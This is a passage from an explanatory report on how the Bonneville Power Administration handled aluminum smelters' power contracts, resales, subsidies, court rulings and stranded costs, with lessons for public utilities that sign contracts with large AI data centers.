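| The illustration above | $25 | $250 | $16.2 million |
| Kaiser's resale, December 2000 | $22.50 | $500 | $34.4 million |
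| Ferndale's buyback, from 2001 | None, as it took no power | About $20 | $1.4 million |

Kaiser earned about 24 times as much as Ferndale's owners for the same quantity of power. Some of the gap came from timing, because December 2000 was near the peak of the market and the Ferndale deal covered two years. But Kaiser also had a right to the market price, while Alcoa and its partners' only alternative to Bonneville's offer was to keep smelting.

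### Why Bonneville paid smelters to stay closed

The buybacks mostly concerned the contracts that began in October 2001. In a review of its own financial crisis, Bonneville Power Administration (2003) describes how it promised 3,300 aMW more than its dams and nuclear plant could reliably supply. It had agreed to sell up to 1,500 aMW to industry and 1,000 aMW to private utilities, and public utilities could request as much as they needed. It expected to buy the shortfall at about $28 per megawatt-hour, but by early 2001, power for the next five years cost up to $100.

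Bonneville calculated that buying all the power it needed would mean raising its rates by about 250 percent, so it asked its customers to use less. By June 2001 they had agreed to cut more than 1,330 average megawatts, in return for payments averaging about $30 per megawatt-hour. Some industrial customers stayed off the system for up to two years for about $20 per megawatt-hour, and most of that money had to go to their workers.

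A $20 buyback also cost Bonneville the $23.50 base price that the smelters would have paid. The total of $43.50 was still less than half the price of five-year power. Hanners puts Bonneville's saving from the Ferndale buyback at about $600 million on 400 MW.

Power prices then collapsed. The spot price averaged about $20 in 2002, so Bonneville was paying some smelters as much to stay closed as it would have paid for the power. Some of them would probably have closed without payment. Aluminum was cheap, and smelter managers had insisted they could not make money if power cost more than about $30. Kaiser's new contract also allowed it to withdraw until Bonneville settled the final price.

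Still, the decision was reasonable when Bonneville made it. As late as April 2001, buyers were paying well over $150 per megawatt-hour for power to be delivered in 2002. At that price, one year's supply for Ferndale would have cost more than $525 million, while the buyback would cost at most $70 million.

### What other customers paid

The Seattle Times' *BPA caught in a crunch* (2001) reported in January that Bonneville expected to raise rates by 60 percent. When the new rates began that October, the surcharge for extra supply was 46 percent on a base of about $22 per megawatt-hour. Forty mostly small utilities avoided the surcharge because they had signed contracts in the late 1990s, when critics thought $22 was too much. By 2003 they were still paying about $22, while other customers paid about $33.

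The smelters caused only part of that increase. Bonneville put the cost of its extra supply at $3.9 billion over five years. It paid industrial customers $260 million, or about 7 percent of that, to stay off the system in 2002 and 2003. Private utilities were due to receive $1.4 billion for reducing their purchases, and they had to pass that money on to households and small farms. The $260 million excludes the cost of power that Bonneville bought because it had promised power to industry, which its review does not list separately.

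GAO (2004) blamed Bonneville's rising costs mainly on its duty to supply whatever power the region's utilities asked for. That duty explains much of the 3,300 aMW, but it did not extend to the smelters. Bonneville chose to serve them after they argued that refusal would devastate their towns. Bonneville Power Administration's *2003 Pacific Northwest Loads and Resources Study* (2004) shows that buybacks, closures and cancelled contracts had reduced what the agency owed to industry to 271 aMW.

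### The companies' defense

Kaiser defended its power sales by pointing to its contract. A spokesperson called its right to sell "crystal clear" and said the company had taken a risk to get it. If aluminum had slumped and power had stayed cheap, Kaiser would have owed Bonneville for power it could not use. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Third Northwest aluminum firm reduces output to sell power*, Bonneville's administrator, Stephen Wright, likewise said that Golden Northwest had a right to resell, and that the contracts allowed this to reduce the risk of having to buy power in a poor aluminum market. George Nethercutt, a congressman from Washington State, thought the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, should not be interfering in the contract.

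The record from 1995 supports the companies on this point. They had agreed to a fixed price for five years, and Bonneville had wanted them to carry the risk. Because they had accepted the loss if prices fell, they had a fair claim to the gain when prices rose.

Critics replied that this was public power, which Bonneville sold at cost to keep plants running. By early 2001 Bonneville was about 1,000 MW short and was buying power for its other customers at the prices that made the resales so profitable. Its spokesman said it was bizarre that buying power back from Kaiser was a better deal than the market offered.

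The argument then moved to how much the companies should share. Bonneville said Kaiser had offered $10 million of an estimated $300 million. Kaiser said it had offered a third of its profits, though nothing in the contract required it to, and that its fixed costs were higher than those of the companies that had settled. The Seattle Times' *Kaiser will shut down aluminum production* (2000) reported that Kaiser would put some of the money towards its next Bonneville contract, at rates at least 35 percent higher. The Steelworkers union, in a statement on the teaching site EconEdLink, contrasted Kaiser with five other companies that had agreed to share the money and fully compensate their laid-off workers. The union was not neutral, having just ended a two-year dispute with Kaiser, but its contrast was accurate for Golden Northwest and Columbia Falls.

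Both sides tended to overlook that closing the smelters helped the region. The industry's electricity use fell from at least 2,500 megawatts to almost nothing, which saved about 22,000 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly twice as much as Californians saved. A strict ban on reselling power would have given the companies less reason to shut down.

Before the crisis, Bonneville had proposed a different rule. In the rate case for 2002 to 2006, Berwager and colleagues testified that Bonneville would resell whatever power a smelter could not use and credit the company, but only up to the price the company had paid. For example, if a smelter paying $23.50 per megawatt-hour gives up 100 MW for 30 days and the power sells for $250, the smelter breaks even and Bonneville keeps about $16.3 million. If the power sells for $15, the smelter loses about $600,000. Kaiser's next contract was stricter. It required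 Kaiser to pay for its power whether or not it used it, and gave it no resale rights. Terms like these prevent windfalls, but they also give a smelter no reason to close in a shortage unless someone pays it to, as Bonneville did in 2001.

### How far an AI site can cut its use

A training run can pause, so the limits on interrupting an AI site are mainly commercial. In May 2025 the software company Emerald AI, with partners including Oracle and Nvidia, tested its software in Phoenix, Arizona, on 256 chips running a mix of jobs. Each job was labeled with how much delay its users would accept. During peak demand on the local grid, the software slowed or paused jobs whose users would accept more delay, cutting the cluster's power by 25 percent for three hours. The remaining jobs kept to their promised performance.

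This cluster was tiny and would draw about 400 kW at 1.5 kW per chip. A mix of small jobs is also easier to cut back than a single training run that uses every chip in the building. The operator of a large run can lower the power limit on all the chips at once and accept slower progress, or stop the run.

In 2024 Google cut the power used by machine-learning jobs during three grid events for Omaha Public Power District, a publicly owned utility in Nebraska. In August 2025 it announced agreements to do the same for Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that sells public power in the Southeast. Google did not give the size of the cuts in the announcement.

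Most power systems need a few hours of relief in a shortage. In February 2025, researchers at Duke University estimated that the existing US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers cut their yearly use by 0.25 percent, in episodes averaging less than two hours. The estimate came from a model that left out limits on particular power lines.

Shortages in the Northwest can last much longer, because they depend on the river. If a 100 MW site repeated the Phoenix result, it would free 75 megawatt-hours, about a thousandth of what a 100 MW smelter frees by closing for a month. To cover Bonneville's forecast low-water shortfall for late April 2027 with AI sites alone, two one-gigawatt sites that normally run at 80 percent of capacity would have to shut down for 15 days.

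Stopping an AI training site would be very expensive. If a one-gigawatt site's chips lose $7 billion in value a year, 15 idle days cost almost $290 million. That is about $1,000 for each megawatt-hour the site gives up, or 50 times what Bonneville paid at Ferndale. A company with spare chips in another region could move some of the work there and lose less, but a public seller would still struggle to repeat the 2001 buybacks with AI sites. If it wants their power in a dry spring, it needs an interruption right in the original contract, negotiated while the company is still eager to be connected.

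### Connections that the grid can cut

Some power sellers already require customers to accept interruptions. For the largest project allowed in BC Hydro's competition, the minimum unpaid cuts total about 2,100 megawatt-hours a year. These cuts would help on the coldest evenings but do little in a drought.

U.S. federal policy has moved towards offering large customers faster grid connections in exchange for flexibility. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, to consider rules for connecting customers larger than 20 MW. His proposal included faster connection studies for customers that agree to be cut off when the grid is short of power. In December the commission ordered PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to offer new types of service to large customers located beside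 power plants, including service that PJM can interrupt.

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued a set of show-cause orders on connecting large loads. Such orders require their recipients to defend their current terms or propose better ones, so they open cases but do not by themselves give any data center a connection. In the opinion article *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, welcomed the orders and predicted that customers who arrive ready to adjust their demand will get power sooner. The prediction is plausible, since a grid operator can connect a customer earlier if it does not have to serve that customer during the hour of the year when the grid is most strained.

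The orders affect public power less directly because the commission's usual authority over utilities' terms does not extend to Bonneville, most city and cooperative utilities, or the main Texas grid. Bonneville would have to write an interruptible service for large loads into its own policies and contracts.

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires utilities to be able to cut off large customers when the grid operator orders emergency outages. The rule covers customers of 75 MW or more that connect to the transmission system after December 31, 2025, and utilities must have the necessary equipment and procedures in place before those customers connect. Some critical facilities are exempt.

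The Texas cutoff is narrower than Bonneville's old right. Bonneville could interrupt smelters to prevent any loss of power to its firm customers, while the Texas cutoff applies only once the grid operator is already ordering cuts. Texas also created a program that pays large customers to reduce their use before an expected emergency, but they get nothing for being cut off once the emergency arrives.

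### Whether an AI company can resell its power

An AI company has much less reason than Kaiser did to close a working site and sell the power. If a chip that accounts for 1.5 kW of load rents for $2 an hour, each megawatt-hour yields about $1,300 in rent, compared with about $103 worth of aluminum in 2000. Only the most extreme price spikes would make resale more profitable than computing.

A company is more tempted to resell its power when its chips are not running. It may have signed for 500 MW before finishing its buildings, or kept a contract for a site full of old chips that earn little. If it holds that power at a fixed price and can sell it, it profits from a shortage without giving up any computing work.

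Whether an AI company can sell power it does not use usually depends on how it buys that power. A retail customer pays for what it uses, and utilities commonly forbid resale. If the site uses less, the utility keeps the power, although the customer may still owe a minimum bill. A company that buys wholesale through a trading subsidiary can own more power than it needs. In late 2025 Meta sought federal permission to trade power through such a subsidiary, so that it could commit to buying from new plants and sell any excess. That could help get plants built, because their owners need long-term buyers. Meta would also profit if prices rose.

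Riot Platforms, a Texas bitcoin miner, has already done something similar to what Kaiser did that December. Its long-term fixed-price contract let it sell back power it did not use. During a heat wave in August 2023, it earned about $24 million that way and another $7 million from programs that pay customers to be ready to cut their use. The bitcoin it produced that month was worth about $9 million. Like the smelters, Riot freed power when others needed it, and its contract let it keep the money.

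Most AI companies' power contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many bar resale. A public utility can set its own resale rule before it signs a contract. It could adopt the one Bonneville proposed in 1999, reselling any power the site leaves unused and crediting the company up to the price it paid. To give the company a reason to cut back in a shortage, the utility could also give it a fixed share of any profit, perhaps the 20 to 25 percent that Golden Northwest gave Bonneville. The rest would go to the utility's other customers.

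## Bargaining with a plant that threatens to close

The smelter owners who resold power in 2000 and 2001 had a contractual right to do so. By 2005 they had few rights left, because their contracts would end in September 2006 and Bonneville had no duty to renew them. They still won new support worth up to $59 million a year, because several towns depended on plants that could not run without cheap power.

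On March 1, 2005, Bonneville held a public meeting in Portland to discuss what it should offer the smelters. According to the meeting notes, Bonneville Power Administration's *Regional Dialogue Direct Service Industries Open Forum* (2005), Administrator Stephen Wright opened by saying that the benefits would be lower than before but not zero. He also said that Bonneville had authority to supply the smelters but no legal responsibility to do so. Because Wright had already ruled out ending the benefits, the companies only had to argue about the amount.

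Terry Mundorf, speaking for a group of public utilities, drew two lessons from the industry's history. The first was that "old smelters don't die, they just go dormant." An idle plant would run again if power was cheap and aluminum expensive, so its owner could return with a request years after the last shutdown. The second was that companies have a business reason to seek concessions after signing a contract and will keep looking for a lower price. Randy Hardy, a former administrator, agreed that the companies "leverage you when they can," though he thought deals shifted in both directions.

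The earlier contracts fit Mundorf's account. Bonneville had linked its price to aluminum in 1986, cut it in 1995 when the smelters could leave, and paid them to stay closed in 2001. Some of those concessions benefited Bonneville. Hardy told the meeting that the aluminum-linked rate had left Bonneville $50 million ahead by 1996.

Speakers disagreed about what the region had gained from the companies' influence. Hardy called the companies public power's best friends because they lobbied hard to hold down Bonneville's costs. Steve Weiss of the Northwest Energy Coalition, an alliance that promotes conservation, replied that this pressure had also led to cuts in useful programs. When the smelters threatened to leave in 1996, he said, Bonneville reduced its conservation spending and the region lost about 100 MW of savings. Marty Kanner, a consultant, asked whether Bonneville was paying for real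 political benefits or acting out of political fear.

### What the companies asked for

Bonneville first proposed to support 500 aMW of smelter demand at a cost of no more than $40 million a year. The companies wanted almost twice as much power.

| Company | Power requested (MW) | Jobs, as the companies reported them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alcoa, Ferndale and Wenatchee | 438 | Close to 900, at less than half of capacity |
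| Columbia Falls | 170 | 150, or 500 at full production |
| Evergreen, Vancouver | 115 | 300 at half production, 600 at full |
| Golden Northwest, Goldendale and The Dalles | 200 | 400, or 1,200 at full production |
| Port Townsend Paper | 20 at peak | 325 |
| Total | 943 | |

Kevin O'Meara of the Public Power Council, which represents public utilities, estimated that 943 MW would cost about $160 million a year and add about $2 per megawatt-hour to his members' rates. He feared that the price would rise once Bonneville accepted the idea of paying.

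Jack Speer of Alcoa said the company only wanted to buy power from a local utility at the ordinary rate, as other long-established industries did. Steve Oliver of Bonneville pointed out that the smelters had had more freedom than those industries to buy on the market, and asked why they wanted the utilities' rate now that market prices were higher. Speer answered that Alcoa would give up that freedom. Brett Wilcox of Golden Northwest asked for less, 100 MW for each of his two smelters, and reminded the meeting that he had paid Bonneville $100 million from his resales.

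Wright asked the utilities why it was fair to serve their new customers but not plants that had bought federal power for decades. John Saven, who led another utility group, answered that Bonneville had to honor its existing contracts with utilities, while the smelters wanted new ones. Bill Drummond, from a Montana utility group, said the companies would get something because they were a political force. But he added that no job was more important than another and that other industries were losing jobs too.

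Hardy thought nobody could predict which smelters would survive. He advised Bonneville to give them a chance but no guarantee, and to let the plants that ran collect the money. Wright endorsed the general idea at the end of the day.

### Cash in place of power, 2006 to 2008

By the time Bonneville made its final decision, the annual ceiling had risen from $40 million to $59 million. Bonneville Power Administration's *Supplement to Administrator's Record of Decision* (2006) set aside 577 average megawatts (aMW) for the five years from October 2006, with 560 for the aluminum companies and 17 for Port Townsend Paper. Alcoa received 320 aMW of the aluminum share, Columbia Falls 140 and Golden Northwest 100.

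Port Townsend would get actual power through its local public utility district, while the aluminum companies would get money. Each smelter bought its power on the market, and Bonneville paid it the difference between a forecast market price and the rate that public utilities paid, up to a limit. A company that used its whole allocation could receive $12 per megawatt-hour, and one that used half could receive $24.

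At full use, 560 aMW is 4.9 million megawatt-hours a year, and a payment of $12 per megawatt-hour totals $59 million. At half use, a payment of $24 per megawatt-hour totals the same amount. Bonneville could therefore spend the full $59 million on plants that were half idle. It reasoned that expensive power might force the smelters to cut output, and that a larger payment per megawatt-hour would keep part of each plant open. Under the draft contract, a company that used less than half its allocation got nothing. The final version lowered that minimum to a quarter.

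Cash had advantages for Bonneville, which knew its maximum cost and did not have to buy power at unpredictable prices or worry that a smelter would fail to pay its bill. A company got nothing for a closed plant, so nobody could repeat Kaiser's windfall.

Bonneville acknowledged that its other customers paid. O'Meara estimated that $160 million would cost customers about $2 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, $59 million would cost them about 74 cents per megawatt-hour, or about $9 a year for a household that used 12 megawatt-hours. Alcoa's share could reach $34 million a year. Few households would attend a hearing over $9, but Alcoa could send executives, and union members and congressional aides came to speak for the plants.

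The utilities did organize on their customers' behalf. They gained a new argument for cutting the smelter payments in 2005, when a court ordered Bonneville to spill more water past its turbines to help young salmon, at a cost of about $75 million that summer. The Public Power Council and Snohomish County's utility district wanted the payments cut to zero, and Springfield's city utility proposed halving them. Industrial Customers of Northwest Utilities, a group of factories that buy from local utilities, said its members employed far more people than the smelters did. Bonneville left the smelter payments at $59 million because its finances for 2006 looked at least as good as it had expected.

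### The first ruling

Alcoa and the cooperatives sued for opposite reasons. Challenges to Bonneville's decisions go straight to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court ruled in December 2008 and amended its opinion in August 2009. *Pacific Northwest, et al v. Department of Energy* (2009), known as the Pacific Northwest Generating Cooperative case, did not fully adopt any party's position.

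| Question | Alcoa | The cooperatives | Bonneville | The court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must Bonneville sell to the smelters? | Yes, indefinitely | No, and its power to make such sales ended in 2001 | It may, but need not | It may, but need not |
| At what price? | A rate based on cost | The market price | Any price both sides accept | It must offer the industrial rate first |
| Can it pay cash instead? | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the deal makes business sense, which this one did not |

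The court rejected Alcoa's claim to permanent service, which the company had already made in 2002. Congress had ordered Bonneville to supply utilities "whenever requested" but had used no such language for smelters.

The judges rejected the payments because of the price Bonneville used to calculate them. In the year to September 2007, public utilities paid an average of $27.33 per megawatt-hour, while the industrial rate was $45.08. Bonneville had based the payments on the utilities' rate, so it was offering smelters power for less than both the market price and the rate Congress had prescribed for them. It had no obligation to do this, and other customers had to cover the cost. The judges wrote that the agency was "simply giving away money" and held that this broke its duty to keep rates as low as "sound business principles" allow.

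Bonneville had defended the payments by citing its long relationship with the smelters and the importance of their jobs to local economies. The court called these reasons laudable but did not accept them as business reasons. Bonneville's lawyer had conceded that keeping the companies in business was not the agency's responsibility. The court also struck down Port Townsend's contract, because the mill would have paid about $29 per megawatt-hour when Bonneville expected a market price of $42.

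### Nine more months of payments

On December 31, 2008, two weeks after the first ruling, Bonneville proposed an amended contract for Alcoa. It accepted public comments until January 6 and signed the contract on January 9. This time it calculated the payment from the industrial rate, which had fallen to $32.70 per megawatt-hour. With market power forecast at $48.05, Alcoa would receive the difference, $15.35, for each megawatt-hour it bought elsewhere, up to $31.9 million over nine months.

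Bonneville argued that a contract based on the industrial rate was lawful without further test, and that "sound business principles" was too vague for judges to apply. It said the deal was sound anyway, because it would prevent an unnecessary shutdown in a recession, keep a customer that might be valuable again, and give the region time to find a lasting solution. The utilities replied that no rational business would pay a customer it did not have to serve.

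In *Pacific Northwest Generating v. BPA* (2010), first issued in August 2009, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the utilities again. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that even if Bonneville used the industrial rate, it still had to show why it should make the deal at all. Courts apply broad standards such as "the public interest," and they routinely ask whether a company's directors had a rational business purpose.

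Bonneville had little evidence to support the deal. It cited the smelters' past usefulness to the power system, but it gained no such benefit by paying Alcoa to buy power from Bonneville's competitors. It had not estimated what Alcoa's future business might be worth. Direct industrial customers took less than 3 percent of its firm power in 2008, and their share had been shrinking for years. Bonneville said it had acted quickly to save the plants, but it did not sign the same deal with Columbia Falls until March, after that company had announced a likely closure.

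The court also found no evidence that Bonneville had considered how small a payment would have kept Alcoa's smelters running. Bonneville had accepted the threat of closure without testing it. Only Alcoa knew the minimum, and a power seller that does not ask will pay whatever the company requests or the budget allows.

In March 2010 the judges amended their opinion to say that an actual sale of power, even at a loss, might deserve more deference because Congress had authorized such sales and Bonneville understood them better than a court could. The utilities did not get an order for refunds. Each side had given up claims for damages in the contracts if a court struck them down, which moved the risk of an unlawful deal from the companies to the customers paying for it. Bonneville Power Administration (2011) concluded that its contracts barred it from recovering overpayments to Alcoa and Columbia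 Falls for the first period it reviewed.

### How the equivalent benefits test works

Bonneville took the rulings to mean that it could sell to a smelter only if the sale's benefits to Bonneville at least equaled its cost, and called this the equivalent benefits test. The cost is mainly the extra money Bonneville could have earned by selling the same power on the market. The benefits can include the value of the right to interrupt the smelter.

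Bonneville also counted an effect it called demand shift. A running smelter adds to regional demand, which raises the market price slightly, so Bonneville earns more on the surplus power it sells to everyone else.

In a hypothetical case, a smelter wants 300 average megawatts for a year, or 2.63 million megawatt-hours. The industrial rate is $35 per megawatt-hour, and the forecast market price is $37.

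| Item | Calculation | Effect on Bonneville |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue given up | $2 on 2.63 million MWh | −$5.3 million |
| Right to interrupt the smelter | $0.80 on 2.63 million MWh | +$2.1 million |
| Demand shift | $0.30 on 12 million MWh of other sales | +$3.6 million |
| Net benefit | | +$0.4 million |

The sale passes the test. If the forecast market price were $38, Bonneville would give up another $2.6 million, and the sale would fail by $2.2 million. The test does not count the smelter's jobs, which would be the same in both cases.

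Demand shift is the weakest item on the list. Bonneville gains from a higher market price, and its customers share that gain through lower rates. But utilities that buy part of their supply on the market pay more, and the test leaves out their loss.

### Alcoa's contract and the 2012 ruling

In December 2009 Bonneville agreed to sell Alcoa up to 320 average megawatts for its Intalco smelter at Ferndale, Washington. The contract ran for 17 months at the industrial rate, and Bonneville delivered actual power. The agency forecast a net benefit of about $10,000 from the contract.

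The full amount for 17 months is about 4 million megawatt-hours, so the forecast profit was a quarter of a cent per megawatt-hour. An error of $1 per megawatt-hour in the expected market price would have changed the result by $4 million. A margin that small suggests Bonneville made the contract as long as it could while still passing the test.

Both sides sued again. Utilities and industrial customers argued that Bonneville should have sold the power for more and used the money to lower their rates. The industrial customers said Bonneville had underestimated the value of selling the power on the market by about $20 million, or $5 per megawatt-hour. They and others also challenged the river flow forecasts, the value placed on interrupting Alcoa's power, and demand shift. Alcoa argued that the test itself was unlawful. It stood to gain from winning, because the contract promised up to five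 more years of power if a court ruled that the test did not apply.

In *Alcoa, Inc. v. BPA* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the 17-month sale. Judge Sandra Ikuta wrote that Bonneville did not have to maximize its profits, and that its calculations were reasonable on the evidence it had in 2009. The court found no evidence that Bonneville was secretly subsidizing jobs, because its written decision had expressly left jobs out of its reasoning. The court also said that Bonneville had no obligation to sell power to Alcoa.

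The judges did not decide whether the equivalent benefits test was the correct reading of the law, and doubted that a court should settle this in the abstract. The test remained Bonneville's own rule, and the court judged each contract separately. The five-year extension could have cost Bonneville as much as $300 million, but the parties had deleted it in May 2012, and the majority dismissed that part of the case as speculative. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point. He thought the industrial rate, properly calculated, should never produce a loss, and that Bonneville had no authority for "micro-economic social engineering to preserve jobs."

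The three rulings strengthened Bonneville's bargaining position. After them, an administrator who refused to help a smelter could tell the town and its members of Congress that the law did not allow a payment for jobs alone, instead of having to defend the refusal as a choice. The companies kept some leverage, because a forecast with a margin of $10,000 leaves plenty of room for judgment.

### Intalco from 2012 to 2023

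Alcoa had been warning about Intalco for years. Geoffrey Cromer, who ran its American smelters, told the 2005 meeting that the plant had the highest costs of any smelter in the country. During the summer of 2012, Bonneville supplied the plant under one-month extensions. At the end of that year, Alcoa and Bonneville signed a contract for 300 aMW that was to last almost ten years.

Alcoa sought concessions three years into its ten-year contract, as Mundorf had predicted. In November 2015, with aluminum prices low, it announced that it would idle Intalco. It postponed the shutdown, and in May 2016 it said the plant would stay open because Bonneville had agreed to new terms.

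In April 2020, after the pandemic had pushed aluminum prices down again, Alcoa announced that it would stop production at Intalco, and about 700 people lost their jobs. Blue Wolf Capital Partners, a New York private equity firm, proposed to buy the smelter, which was still intact, and reopen it. The Machinists union, whose members had worked there, campaigned for the plan and promoted Intalco as a source of aluminum made with low-carbon hydropower. Washington's legislature set aside $10 million in 2022 to help with the restart.

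The state's $10 million was far too little to solve Intalco's power problem. The plant could make 279,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, which takes about 460 aMW at 14.5 megawatt-hours per tonne. If the market price was $20 per megawatt-hour above the industrial rate, Bonneville would give up about $80 million a year by supplying the whole plant, and the state money would cover six or seven weeks of that.

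Blue Wolf needed a long supply contract at a price the smelter could afford, because reopening the plant without one would have been too risky for any buyer. Public utilities had reason to oppose this, since Bonneville would have had to divert power from its surplus sales or buy more, and either would have put upward pressure on their rates. Under the court's rulings, Bonneville could not justify that cost by pointing to the 700 jobs. Bonneville and Blue Wolf had not reached an agreement by the end of 2022, and in March 2023 Alcoa announced that Intalco would close permanently.

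Mundorf's rule about dormant smelters did not hold for Intalco. The union, the legislature and a willing buyer all supported the plant, as similar allies had in 2006. But Bonneville now had more buyers for its power and a reason to refuse that it could defend in court.

### Could an AI site gain the same hold?

Jobs explain more of the smelters' influence in 2006 than revenue does, because the smelters were buying little federal power by then. The plants were among the largest employers in small towns, and workers could describe at a meeting what closure would do to them. A large AI site with 300 permanent jobs would have fewer such workers, and many of its technicians could find similar work at other data centers.

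A county can still come to depend on an AI site for tax revenue. Data centers have supplied more than a third of general revenue in recent budgets in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them. Much of the taxable value is in the computers, which lose value quickly, so the county's income depends on the company replacing them every few years. Each replacement is a chance for the company to ask for better terms.

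In Washington State, the county government and the public utility district are separate bodies. If an AI company asks the district for a lower rate, the county may press the district to agree, because the county would keep the tax revenue while electricity customers paid for the discount. Schools and fire districts that share the property tax would have the same reason to press for it.

The utility may also depend on the site. In the earlier example, a district with 60 aMW of existing demand takes on a site that uses 100 aMW, so one customer buys more than 60 percent of its power. In its later decades, Bonneville never relied that heavily on all the smelters combined. Umatilla Electric Cooperative's growth since 2013 shows that a small utility can become this dependent within ten years. Its board would then find it hard to refuse the site's demands, even if it doubted the threat to close.

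An AI company could also appeal to national security, which was a good reason to supply aluminum plants in 1941. President Biden's January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure presented domestic data centers as a matter of national security, and the Trump administration has also pushed to build them quickly. A local board can count jobs and tax payments, but it cannot easily check a claim that the country needs a particular site. The claim also brings in federal officials, who do not pay the district's electricity bills. Bonneville is part of the Department of Energy, so it may face this pressure more directly than a local utility.

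A utility selling power to an AI training site has less to fear from a threat to leave than Bonneville did in smelter towns, because while power is scarce, another company would probably want the site's connection. But if the AI boom ends, several companies might cut back together, and the utility would have no other buyer at a similar price. The smelters also tended to ask for help at the same time, because aluminum prices affected them all.

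A local utility board does not have to follow the equivalent benefits test, but it could adopt the test before it signs its first contract. Suppose the 100 aMW site asks for a discount of $5 per megawatt-hour, which would cost the utility $4.4 million a year, and offers in exchange to shut down for 100 hours a year when power is scarce. That would free 10,000 megawatt-hours. If power in those hours costs the utility $200 per megawatt-hour more than the site pays, the offer is worth $2 million a year, enough to justify a discount of about $2.30. The utility would get nothing in return for the other $2.70, so the company should have to open its accounts to the board and show that it would really leave without it.

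## Who pays if the customer leaves

A utility board that turns down a request for a discount needs to know what the utility would lose if the company left. Most of the loss is money already spent or promised. A utility builds lines and substations for a big customer, and signs contracts to buy power, years before the customer's bills cover the cost. Any cost the bills have not covered when the customer leaves is called stranded cost. A public utility has no shareholders to absorb it, so its other customers pay unless the contract provides otherwise.

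### Adding up a stranded cost

The sum has five parts:

stranded cost = unrecovered investment + remaining purchase commitments − resale value − minimum bills still owed − deposits

Resale value is what the utility can earn by selling the power, or use of the lines, to someone else. Minimum bills and deposits count only if the utility can collect them.

Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines for an AI site that uses 400 aMW, and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, or $20 million a year. If the company leaves at the end of year eight, it has paid $160 million, and $440 million has not been recovered, leaving out interest. If the utility had borrowed the money at 5 percent and repaid it like a home mortgage, with mostly interest in the early payments, it would still owe about $514 million.

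| After year eight | Left for other customers |
| --- | --- |
| No exit fee and no new tenant | $440 million |
| Exit fee of $200 million, no new tenant | $240 million |
| New tenant after two years, using half of the lines | $240 million |
| New tenant after two years, using all of the lines | $40 million |
| The same full tenant, plus the exit fee | Nothing, with $160 million to spare |

A replacement tenant is worth more to the utility than a large exit fee, but the utility cannot arrange one in advance, while it can count on a fee if the company is able to pay. The refund question in the last row is worth settling in the contract, because a departing company will want its fee back once somebody else is paying for the lines.

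Power purchases can also raise or lower the total. If the utility has committed to buy the site's power for four more years at $70 per megawatt-hour and the market price has fallen to $50, it loses about $280 million on resale, and the stranded cost rises to $720 million. If the market price is $90, it gains about $280 million, and the stranded cost falls to $160 million.

Unpaid costs add more to each megawatt-hour at a smaller utility, which has fewer other sales to spread them over. An unpaid $20 million a year adds about 33 cents per megawatt-hour if the utility has 7,000 average megawatts (aMW) of other sales, and $4.57 if it has 500 aMW.

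### Five nuclear plants

The Northwest's largest stranded cost came from plants built for demand growth that did not happen. In the late 1960s, Bonneville and the region's utilities expected electricity use to grow by about 7 percent a year, which would double it in roughly a decade. Their forecasts included demand from the smelters. At their peak, Bonneville's industrial customers used as much electricity as three 1,200 MW nuclear plants would produce running 70 percent of the time (840 aMW each).

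The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utility districts and city utilities, set out to build five nuclear plants, three at Hanford and two at Satsop, near the coast. It had never built a large reactor. It financed the plants in two ways, and who lost money depended on how each plant was financed.

Bonneville backed the debt for the first two plants and most of the third through net billing. Each participating utility paid for a share of a plant, gave Bonneville the right to the power, and deducted the payment from its Bonneville bill. For example, a utility with a $10 million Bonneville bill and a $4 million share of plant costs paid $4 million to the Supply System and $6 million to Bonneville. Bonneville then raised its rates to make up the missing $4 million, so all its customers paid for the plants, whether or not the plants ever ran.

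Bonneville could not do the same for plants 4 and 5, because a change in tax rules had made the method too expensive and the plants' costs were outgrowing the bills it could credit. In 1976, the Supply System got 88 public and cooperative utilities to agree to pay for the two plants themselves, whether or not it finished them. That year, Bonneville also warned the utilities that it could not meet their growth in demand after mid-1983.

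The estimated cost of the five nuclear plants rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion by 1981. Meanwhile, growth in electricity demand slowed. At 2 percent a year, demand rises only 22 percent in a decade, and rising power prices, partly caused by the plants, held demand down further. The Supply System cancelled plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. It stopped work on plant 1 that year and on plant 3 in 1983, and abandoned both in 1994. Only plant 2 opened, in 1984, and Bonneville still sells its output.

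The Supply System had borrowed $2.25 billion for plants 4 and 5. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's cities and public utility districts, which held most of the shares, had lacked the legal authority to promise payment for power they might not receive. The Supply System defaulted that summer, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. Bondholders eventually got back part of their money through a settlement of about $750 million.

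Bonneville's customers paid for the other three plants. Those costs were a large part of the reason its rates rose by nearly 250 percent between 1979 and 1983. The smelters responded by cutting production, which left Bonneville with fewer sales to cover its fixed costs.

Cost overruns and slow growth were the main causes of the program's failure, and it would have failed even if every potline had kept running. But planners had counted the smelters as steady customers, and the smelters turned out to be the customers most likely to stop buying when the bill for new plants arrived.

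Demand forecasts now depend far more on a single industry. In *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills*, Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues (2026) attribute 61 to 70 percent of projected growth in U.S. electricity demand from 2025 to 2035 to data centers. If only half of that data center growth occurs, total growth will be about a third lower than forecast.

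### The charge for keeping Wenatchee shut

Alcoa's smelter at Wenatchee got power from Chelan County's public utility district, which owns two large dams on the Columbia. Under a contract signed in 2008, Alcoa was to receive about a quarter of the dams' output from 2011 to 2028. The contract also included a charge if the smelter shut down for a long time.

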